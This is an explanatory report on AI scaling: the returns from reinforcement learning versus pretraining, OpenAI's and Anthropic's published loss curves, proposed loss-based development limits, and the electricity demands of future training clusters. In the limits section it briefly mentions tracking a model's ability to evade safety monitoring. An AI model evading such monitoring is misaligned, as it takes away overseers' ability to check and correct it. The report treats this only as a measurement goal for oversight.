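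Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. The new methods made later training more productive, so a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training. With the new methods, it would have got an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

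OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more good training problems than it had. It would also have needed to run more experiments, each slower and more expensive because the model generates long attempts during RL. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023, so OpenAI scaled up RL on a smaller model and released it. Its spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

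This saving can't be repeated indefinitely. When RL takes 1 percent of the compute, tripling it adds only 2 percent to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL compute is growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would match pretraining compute in eight months. Tripling it again would then double the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

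Total compute is becoming harder to define because the training figure for a small model usually leaves out the compute used for the large model that generated some of its training text.

### Ord's case that the gains are expensive

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in several essays from 2025 on that RL and longer answers are poor substitutes for pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* he compared the slopes in OpenAI's graphs for o1. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Since RL had about half the effect, matching a 100-fold increase in answering compute would take about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

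Ord then compared both with pretraining. Drawing partly on Jones's work with Hex, he assumed that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance as much as about a thousandfold increase in compute for answering. Matching that improvement through RL would take a millionfold increase. This result depends heavily on the thousandfold assumption. Jones's own figures give about 250 instead, which lowers the required RL increase to about 60,000-fold. A developer that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining couldn't afford even that increase.

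He also argued that RL teaches very little per FLOP. In pretraining, every token supplies a correction. In a recipe like DeepSeek's, 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, produce only 16 right-or-wrong marks. Generating the attempts and training on them takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The same total compute could pretrain the model on more than 200,000 tokens of text. But ordinary web pages may teach a model nothing about solving a hard problem, so counting corrections understates the value of useful ones.

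Ord points out that a developer pays for pretraining once, but longer answers add to the cost of every question a user asks. He concluded that most of the gain from reasoning models came from longer answers, and that for some models, the cost of doing work that takes a person an hour was approaching what a person would charge. If each advance needs much more computation per task, a model could be able to do a job years before anyone could afford to use it.

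### Replies from measured costs

A rising cost per task would support Ord's argument only if it grew faster than the length of the tasks, which is also increasing. If a model completes a two-hour programming task for $10 and a later model completes a 16-hour task for $80, the cost is eight times as high, but so is the cost of hiring a programmer for the same work. At $100 an hour for the programmer, the model costs 5 percent as much as the person in both cases.

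A comment on *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, an article from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests this test, comparing the doubling time of inference costs with that of the time horizon. Redwood's more detailed analysis of costs on METR's tasks concluded that AI had not improved by becoming less affordable. Success also tends to rise quickly with the first dollars spent and slowly with the last, so reaching a model's best performance costs much more than reaching a level slightly below it.

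Ord's point is strongest for the newest model on its hardest tasks. The price of reaching any fixed level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a task that is too expensive for a model today may be cheap enough in a year or two. But this decline doesn't help a developer trying to reach a level that no model has reached.

Some evidence also suggests that training after pretraining continues to improve models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each one's pretrained base (its error in predicting fresh text), then fitted the final ECI score to that loss and the release date. At a constant loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95 percent range 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the best open models. Gains from outside pretraining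 were therefore continuing among open models, though they may differ for closed ones.

METR researchers have since offered a related explanation for why the ECI didn't speed up in 2026 when OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models differ in how well they turn extra output into better results, and that OpenAI's models have differed in how much they relied on this skill. The hypothesis comes from a lightly reviewed note, but if it is right, using a long answer productively is a separate ability that developers can improve.

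Progress on the ECI has not slowed since Ord's first essays on RL. The leading score rose by 12 points from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 18 points a year. This doesn't cleanly test his argument, because OpenAI's pretraining was improving again by then, and outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from RL.

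## Whether pretraining stopped improving between 2023 and 2025

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than AI companies had expected. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some of the company's researchers doubted it was reliably better at coding. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic.

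Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He still believed in scale, but said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". In a talk that December, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already responded to the reports by posting "there is no wall".

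### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was the company's largest model yet, and developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI's launch figures compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
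| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 got a cool reception, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would stop offering the model to developers. Few customers wanted to pay so much for a model that scored lower than the cheaper o3-mini on all three tests. But o3-mini owed its lead to reinforcement learning (RL) and long answers, so it was the wrong model for judging whether pretraining still worked. GPT-4o is a better comparison, and GPT-4.5 scored higher than it on every test.

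The gain was also about the normal size. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among the model's builders, quotes one of them saying that OpenAI treated each whole GPT number as a 100-fold increase. Half a number would then be a tenfold increase, which matches the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. The lower estimate is only three times GPT-4's compute. Judging by the Llama models, a three- to tenfold increase in training compute should add between 4 and 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-4.5 scored almost 9 points above GPT-4o.

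### What a plateau could mean

Pretraining could have seemed to stall for different reasons. The scaling law might have failed, so that a much larger run no longer lowered the loss as the formulas predict. Sutskever's point that there is only one internet is a version of this, since the formulas depend on a continuing supply of fresh text. Or the companies might not have scaled up, because of engineering trouble or a shortage of chips, in which case nobody had tested the law. They might also have had the chips and used them for something that improved models more, such as RL.

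If the scaling law failed, a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute should have almost the same loss as GPT-4. If companies instead held back on compute, loss should stay flat until someone trains a bigger model, and then fall. It is hard to tell from loss figures whether a company held back by necessity or by choice.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders had no such figures for the leading models until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published 13 OpenAI models' loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Because the code is private, the models should not have seen it in training. OpenAI had already used this kind of test for some time. One of GPT-4.5's builders called the internal codebase the best unseen text they had, and said "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). So OpenAI didn't invent the test to suit its 2026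 results, although it may have changed the exact sample.

The table combines values from Pachocki's post and Anthropic's reply. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes the post, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the reply. The last column is *e* to the power of minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

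| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 2.47 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

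Pretraining plateaued between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2's loss was only slightly lower than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 still scored about the same as GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 is the most important exception because it was the only clearly larger model, and its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4's, by just under 4 percent. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's 2020 formula predicts a fall of 11 percent and the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts about 1.5 percent. GPT-4.5's result lies between the two, though this is a weak test because nobody fitted either formula to OpenAI's code. The record is much more consistent with OpenAI mostly not scaling up pretraining than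 with the scaling laws no longer holding.

The record also contains fewer than 13 independent results, although it covers 13 models. AI Futures Project infers that many of OpenAI's products share a base model, so several consecutive points at the same loss may represent a single pretraining run.

### METR's fit

Two days after OpenAI published the record, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to it, with the best fit when the lines met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model that OpenAI had also plotted. Techkoll reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

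Getting from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

Loss appears to fall seven times as fast in 2026 as before largely because the earlier average combines an initial drop with almost three flat years. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI released its first GPT-3.5 models in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, so loss was then falling by at least 0.08 a year. The 2026 rate is about twice that minimum.

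A speed-up still needs explaining, because under the scaling laws, steady growth in compute should make the yearly fall in loss smaller over time.

### Delayed scaling

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks people already knew most of what is needed to explain the jump. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it had solved its pretraining problems, it could use the improvements and the extra chips together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, brought together the results of two years of research. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, and gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, which is enough time for a further increase in scale.

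The size of the jump makes this plausible. Assume that the part of the loss above the floor E shrinks with compute as it does in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Going from about 0.90, roughly GPT-5.2's loss, to 0.76 then takes

((0.90 − E) ÷ (0.76 − E))^5.6

times as much compute, or an equivalent gain from better methods. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, and the answer depends on it:

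| Floor | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4× |
| 0.5 | 11× |
| 0.6 | 34× |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total fleet of chips grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If pretraining had not advanced during that time and was then given its earlier share of the chips, the extra compute alone could explain the jump for any floor up to about 0.55. Better methods would make the jump even easier to explain.

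gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it in its analysis. That seems right, because it explains both the flat stretch and the speed-up. It also predicts that the fall in loss will slow down in 2027, since a company can catch up only once, and OpenAI's next few models will test this. Pachocki, by contrast, writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as that year.

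### Better methods and AI researchers

Other companies have shown that better methods alone can produce a jump of this size. Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost around $500,000. Magic then trained with ten times as much compute and got a lower loss than any publicly available base model. But these gains are measured against published recipes, and OpenAI's unpublished recipe may already have included many of the same improvements before 2026.

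Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms rather than to more compute alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His figures support this, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than half the higher estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

AI systems may have found some of these improvements themselves. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labor has already about doubled the pace of research without running short of compute for experiments. That would not explain METR's result by itself. If loss fell at a rate proportional to the pace of research, doubling that pace would raise the rate from 0.022 to 0.044 a year, well below the measured 0.156. Davidson also thinks that some of the recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for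 example through RL, rather than from greater research effort.

AI research has the most worrying implications of these explanations, because better AI researchers could keep producing better AI researchers, while a company can catch up only once. For 2026, it is probably a contributing cause but not the main one.

### Whether the measurement is at fault

Toby Ord, who argued that RL scales poorly, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. Every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard sample raises every model's loss, which limits the effect of chance on the comparison. A small sample could still give too much weight to one programming language or project that the newer models happen to predict well.

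Mowshowitz raises another possible problem, which is that the models split text differently. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o uses one about twice as large. A larger vocabulary produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If GPT-4 splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, its total loss is 910. An equally good model that splits the same file into 950 tokens has the same total loss but an average of 0.96.

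If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the record understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the plateau began later than it appears to. The change can't explain the fall in 2026, two years after GPT-4o came out. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so they could get better at predicting code without getting better at much else. Ivanov tested something similar on open models, using three datasets each for code, web text and miscellaneous text, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Losses on the three groups were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of group. This makes Ord's objection less likely to matter much, though OpenAI's mix of training text could differ from the open models'.

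### Data that would decide

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI improved them only through scale. If they lie well below it, OpenAI's methods or training text also improved, and the vertical gap shows by how much. Plotting just GPT-5.2 and the model that reached 0.76 would be enough for a first answer.

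Developers also train series of small models to plan a large one. If OpenAI published the results of one such series for its 2023 recipe and another for its 2026 recipe, outsiders could see whether the newer recipe only lowers the loss curve or also makes it steeper, in which case the recipe's advantage would keep growing with scale.

It would also help to know when each training run finished, because a plot of release dates makes progress look uneven if a company holds back one model and rushes out the next. Even with this data, separating the contributions of human and AI research would require records of who or what found each improvement and how long similar discoveries took before.

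### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. He led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

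Anthropic measured loss on its own code, so only the shape of its curve, not the level, can be compared with OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

This is the best evidence against a general limit on pretraining. If the scaling law had failed or useful text had run out in 2023, Anthropic's pretraining should have stopped improving too. The plateau was mostly at OpenAI, and many people mistook it for a limit of the technology because OpenAI had the best-known models. The curve also makes a measurement error less likely, because a second company found some acceleration on different code. It fits delayed scaling less well, because a company that never stopped improving its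 pretraining had less to catch up on.

### Loss as a measure between companies

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support his proposal that developers set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

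A limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Developers could also manipulate the number, for example through the format of the test. Ivanov's extreme case is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable.

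Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with much more RL, which might be more dangerous. He would rather track a score for the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies, since only they could check the figures for unreleased models. His objections are sound, but his alternatives also have problems. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the maximum, and there is no agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research.

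In a study of open reasoning models, Ivanov estimated that progress would continue at 52 percent of its pace if loss stopped falling, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. The best open models gained 13.3 ECI points a year, and the estimated gain at constant loss was 6.9 points a year. His fit covers models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters and explains 90 percent of the variation in their scores.

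Roughly half of the open models' progress therefore coincided with lower loss, so pretraining was still contributing in 2025. A limit on pretraining that held loss constant could at most halve their rate of improvement, if the estimate carries over. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly for the leading closed models. Companies would also move the freed compute and researchers to RL and longer answers, which might recover some of the lost speed.

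## Electricity: what future training could require

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew about 22 megawatts (MW). About two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on one that drew about 150 MW, and the largest AI site in late 2026 has capacity for more than 1,200 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. A developer that can pay for the chips also needs a power supply for them, and a large new grid connection can take more than four years.

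### From chips to watts

A cluster's power demand is

power = chips × rated power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, the rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and other building systems add 10 to 30 percent. For the 100,000 H100s in xAI's first Memphis cluster, the sum is

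100,000 × 700 × 2 × 1.1 = 154 million watts

which is close to the 150 MW that EPRI gives. The same sum for GPT-4's 25,000 A100s, at 400 watts each, gives 22 MW. The overhead may be somewhat higher in newer buildings, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the chips' share of the total at about 40 percent, which implies a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.2.

Estimating a training run's power demand from its compute requires first estimating the number of chips. Grok 4's training used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 167,000 H100s and 260 MW if done in 100 days at 35 percent of the chips' peak speed. EPRI assumed at least 100,000 chips for Grok 4, because nobody outside xAI knew how many were running. Its estimate of 100 to 150 MW for the largest runs of early 2025 may therefore be too low for Grok 4.

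### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Compute for the largest runs has grown 4 to 5× a year, while their power demand has grown about 2.2×. Newer chips do more operations per watt, and longer runs spread the work over more days, so fewer chips have to run at once. EPRI divides one growth rate by the other two:

4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27

Here 1.26 is the yearly growth in run length and 1.4 is the yearly gain in chip efficiency. With 5× growth in compute, the answer would be 2.8. The calculation matches the measured 2.2 about as well as one could expect, given that the three rates come from different sets of models and chips.

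A training run that takes twice as long on half the chips draws less power at its peak but uses the same total energy. Because frontier runs have become longer, their energy use has grown faster than their power draw, at about 2.9× a year (4 ÷ 1.4).

The estimated annual gain in energy efficiency depends on which chips go into the average. Efficiency improved by 40 percent a year across nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, but by 26 percent a year across a broader set of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023. Nvidia's B200 does 62 percent more operations per watt than the H100 did two years earlier, a gain of 27 percent a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU is 67 percent more efficient than its predecessor, which came out little more than a year earlier.

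### The forecast of August 2025

EPRI and Epoch AI projected each factor separately, then drew random combinations of the growth rates to get a range for power.

| Factor | Past growth per year | Assumed growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Chip efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Run length | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Power of the largest runs | 2.2× | 2.6× (2.2–2.9) |

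The 33 percent is the average of the two measured efficiency trends. The 52 percent also assumes that a switch to 8-bit arithmetic doubles efficiency over five years. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest runs would need 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The upper figure of 16 GW is roughly 1 percent of the total capacity of US power plants, which is about 1,300 GW.

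Power grows faster in this forecast than it did in the past because the forecast assumes that training runs will lengthen more slowly while compute keeps growing at the same rate. This is its most doubtful assumption, as EPRI acknowledges. Developers who can't make runs longer may accept slower growth in compute. Without longer runs, compute would have grown about 2.7× a year since 2018. At that rate, with chips becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, power would grow 1.9× a year and the largest run would need only about 2 GW by 2030. EPRI and Epoch AI also didn't model in detail whether utilities could supply the power.

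For all AI in the United States, they started from 5 GW in 2025, half of an estimated world total of 10 GW, and tried several growth rates:

| Basis of the projection | Growth per year | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia computing power, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 70 GW |
| Capital spending, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 50 GW |
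| Capital spending, by Bloomberg's forecast | 5% | 30 GW |

(The spending rows give the growth in spending, which adds new capacity every year even when it stays level.)

According to EPRI's summary, US AI could exceed 50 GW and use over 5 percent of the country's generating capacity. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because 50 GW is 3.8 percent of the country's 1,300 GW capacity. Reaching 5 percent would take 65 GW, which only the highest projection exceeds. Epoch AI more carefully writes that 50 GW "would approach 5%".

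### Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected far higher power demand in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. The 100 GW cluster would cost more than a trillion dollars and use over 20 percent of US electricity production.

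Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is 6 to 25 times EPRI's estimate for a single training run, mostly because he assumed faster growth, which compounds. He assumed tenfold growth every two years, or about 3.2× a year, compared with EPRI's central rate of 2.6×. He also started from a larger cluster. Their percentages are even further apart, at 20% and 1%, because he measured energy over a year and EPRI measured capacity.

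### Forecasts for all data centers

Most official forecasts cover every kind of data center, including those that store photos and run company payrolls. The newest one for the United States is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers counted the servers that manufacturers had shipped or expected to ship, assumed how long each would last and how heavily it would be used, and added storage, networks and cooling. They estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity. A terawatt-hour is the energy that 1 GW delivers in 1,000 hours. For 2030, their main estimate is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

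The most important unknown in the model is how often the AI servers that answer questions are busy and how much power they use when idle. In the main estimate, they are busy 20 percent of the time and draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent adds 133 TWh to the 2030 total, more than any other single change tested.

Smith and colleagues assume that training took 35 percent of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take about 20 percent in 2030. AI servers would use 55 percent of all data center electricity by then, so training would use about 71 TWh a year, or 81 TWh with cooling. That would be enough for about four 100-day runs at 8 GW each, with nothing left for smaller models. If several companies each train at the scale EPRI and Epoch AI forecast, Berkeley's share for training is probably too low.

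EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity in 2030. This range is 60 percent higher than the institute's previous one.

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that data centers' electricity consumption worldwide will roughly double from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 percent of world demand, while consumption at AI-focused sites triples. These figures are hard to reconcile with Berkeley's. If both were right, the United States would account for 68 percent of the world's data center electricity in 2030, but the IEA put its recent share at 45 percent. Smith and colleagues may overcount, since they assume that every custom chip from companies such as Google goes to a US site. The IEA, meanwhile, expects equipment shortages to hold back construction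 until 2030.

Even the total for a past year depends on the definition. Our World in Data shows a second estimate for 2025 of 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining. AI alone used about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity that year, by the estimate of Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*

### Why the published shares differ

| Estimate for 2030 | What it counts | Share | Of what |
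|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, top of range | One training run | about 1% | US capacity |
| EPRI | All US AI | over 5% | US capacity |
| Aschenbrenner | One cluster | over 20% | US electricity over a year |
| Smith and colleagues | All US data centers | 11.8% | US electricity over a year |
| EPRI, 2026 scenarios | All US data centers | 9–17% | US electricity over a year |
| IEA | All data centers worldwide | about 3% | World electricity over a year |

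Capacity and energy give very different percentages because most power plants don't run all the time. If all 1,300 GW of US capacity ran nonstop, it would produce about 11,400 TWh a year. Berkeley's figures imply that the country used about 4,100 TWh in 2024, or 36 percent of that. A constant load's share of the year's energy is therefore 2.8 times its share of capacity.

| Load | Energy | Share of US capacity | Share of a year's US electricity |
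|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GW for 100 days | 19 TWh | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 8 GW for a year | 70 TWh | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 100 GW for a year | 876 TWh | 7.7% | 21% |

(These shares use consumption. As a share of generation they would be slightly lower, because power lines lose some of what the plants produce.)

Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is right for a cluster that runs all year. Such a cluster would use 16 percent of the roughly 5,500 TWh that Smith and colleagues expect the country to use in 2030. A single training run uses much less electricity than its cluster does in a year, but the owner is unlikely to leave such expensive chips idle when the run ends, and a utility has to plan for the cluster. AI data centers also draw less than their maximum, typically averaging 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

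### What companies had built by late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, was last updated on 23 November 2026. It lists each site's IT power, which is the electrical capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. Dividing IT power by the site's computing capacity in H100 equivalents gives the watts needed per H100 equivalent.

| Site | IT power | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Watts per H100-equivalent |
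|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 827 |

An H100 and its share of the server need about 1,400 watts, so four of these sites use about 40 percent less power than H100s would for the same computing. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, saves much less.

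The figures are approximate. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, ranked Colossus 2 second, with only 946 MW.

Construction has kept up with the 2025 forecast. If the largest training run's power demand grew 2.2 to 2.9× a year from 100 MW, it would reach 410 to 680 MW by late 2026. Colossus 2 could power a run twice that size, but no company has disclosed such a run, and SpaceXAI shares the site with other users. Oracle had planned 1.2 GW at Abilene by 2026, and the site now has 1.0 to 1.2 GW, including cooling.

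The white paper's estimate for AI as a whole looks too low. It put the world's AI data center capacity at 10 GW at the start of 2025, and its growth rates imply about 16 GW by the end of the year. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is about 30 GW. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap, but the US forecast has also risen. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, twice the August 2025 figure.

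Aschenbrenner's forecast has also done well so far. He expected a cluster of about 1 GW and a million H100-equivalents around 2026, and Colossus 2 exceeds both.

His later steps require faster growth than has been observed. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3× a year. It also found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year. The ratio of the two annual growth rates is 1.43, which is consistent with the 40 percent yearly gain in chip efficiency.

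If the record for power kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's level, it would reach about 16 GW at the start of 2030 and 100 GW in early 2032. But Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI knows to be under construction, is due to have 2.3 GW in mid-2028, about half what that trend requires. If the record doubled every ten months from there, it would reach about 8 GW at the start of 2030, in the middle of the range forecast in 2025. Companies may still announce larger sites, since the biggest ones have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

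### Gas turbines and spare grid capacity

Utilities take 55 months or more to process requests for grid connections above 200 MW. Many developers therefore plan to generate their own power. A third of planned US data centers would have their own supply, mostly gas, according to a Cleanview study cited in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

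On-site gas plants need spare capacity because turbines break down and require maintenance, and because the load from AI training can swing by more than half of a site's capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center draws, so a 1 GW data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas plant. Orders for turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers are short of capacity. Only about a fifth of the US on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas at data centers worldwide by 2030, which would help a great deal but falls well short of 100 GW.

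The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours. Tyler Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it could take on 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual electricity use by the equivalent of about 22 hours at full power. A training run could easily absorb that loss. Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. The obstacles are mostly contracts and engineering.

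Developers can also pay more for electricity than most customers can. Electricity makes up about a tenth of the hourly cost of a modern AI chip, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of computation by about 10 percent. This is the best reason to think power shortages will delay projects more often than stop them.

### Training across many sites

A developer that can't get 10 GW of power at one site might get it by splitting a training run across 23 sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes such a run, using sites near existing gas plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km loop of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites.

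The sites would use data parallelism, as clusters inside one data center already do, and exchange their corrections after every step. The question is whether the exchange takes too long:

1. The example model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million steps.
2. To finish in 100 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds.
3. Light in fiber needs 24 milliseconds to travel round the loop.
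4. Sending 16 bits for each parameter over a link of 6 million gigabits a second takes another 190 milliseconds or so.

The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5 percent of each step, even if the chips sit idle during it. The link would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost only about $410 million, compared with around $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

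The run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. Its 2,000 trillion tokens are far more than the estimated stock of public text, so a real run of this size would probably spend much of its compute on synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This work is easier to spread out because separate attempts at a problem can run independently.

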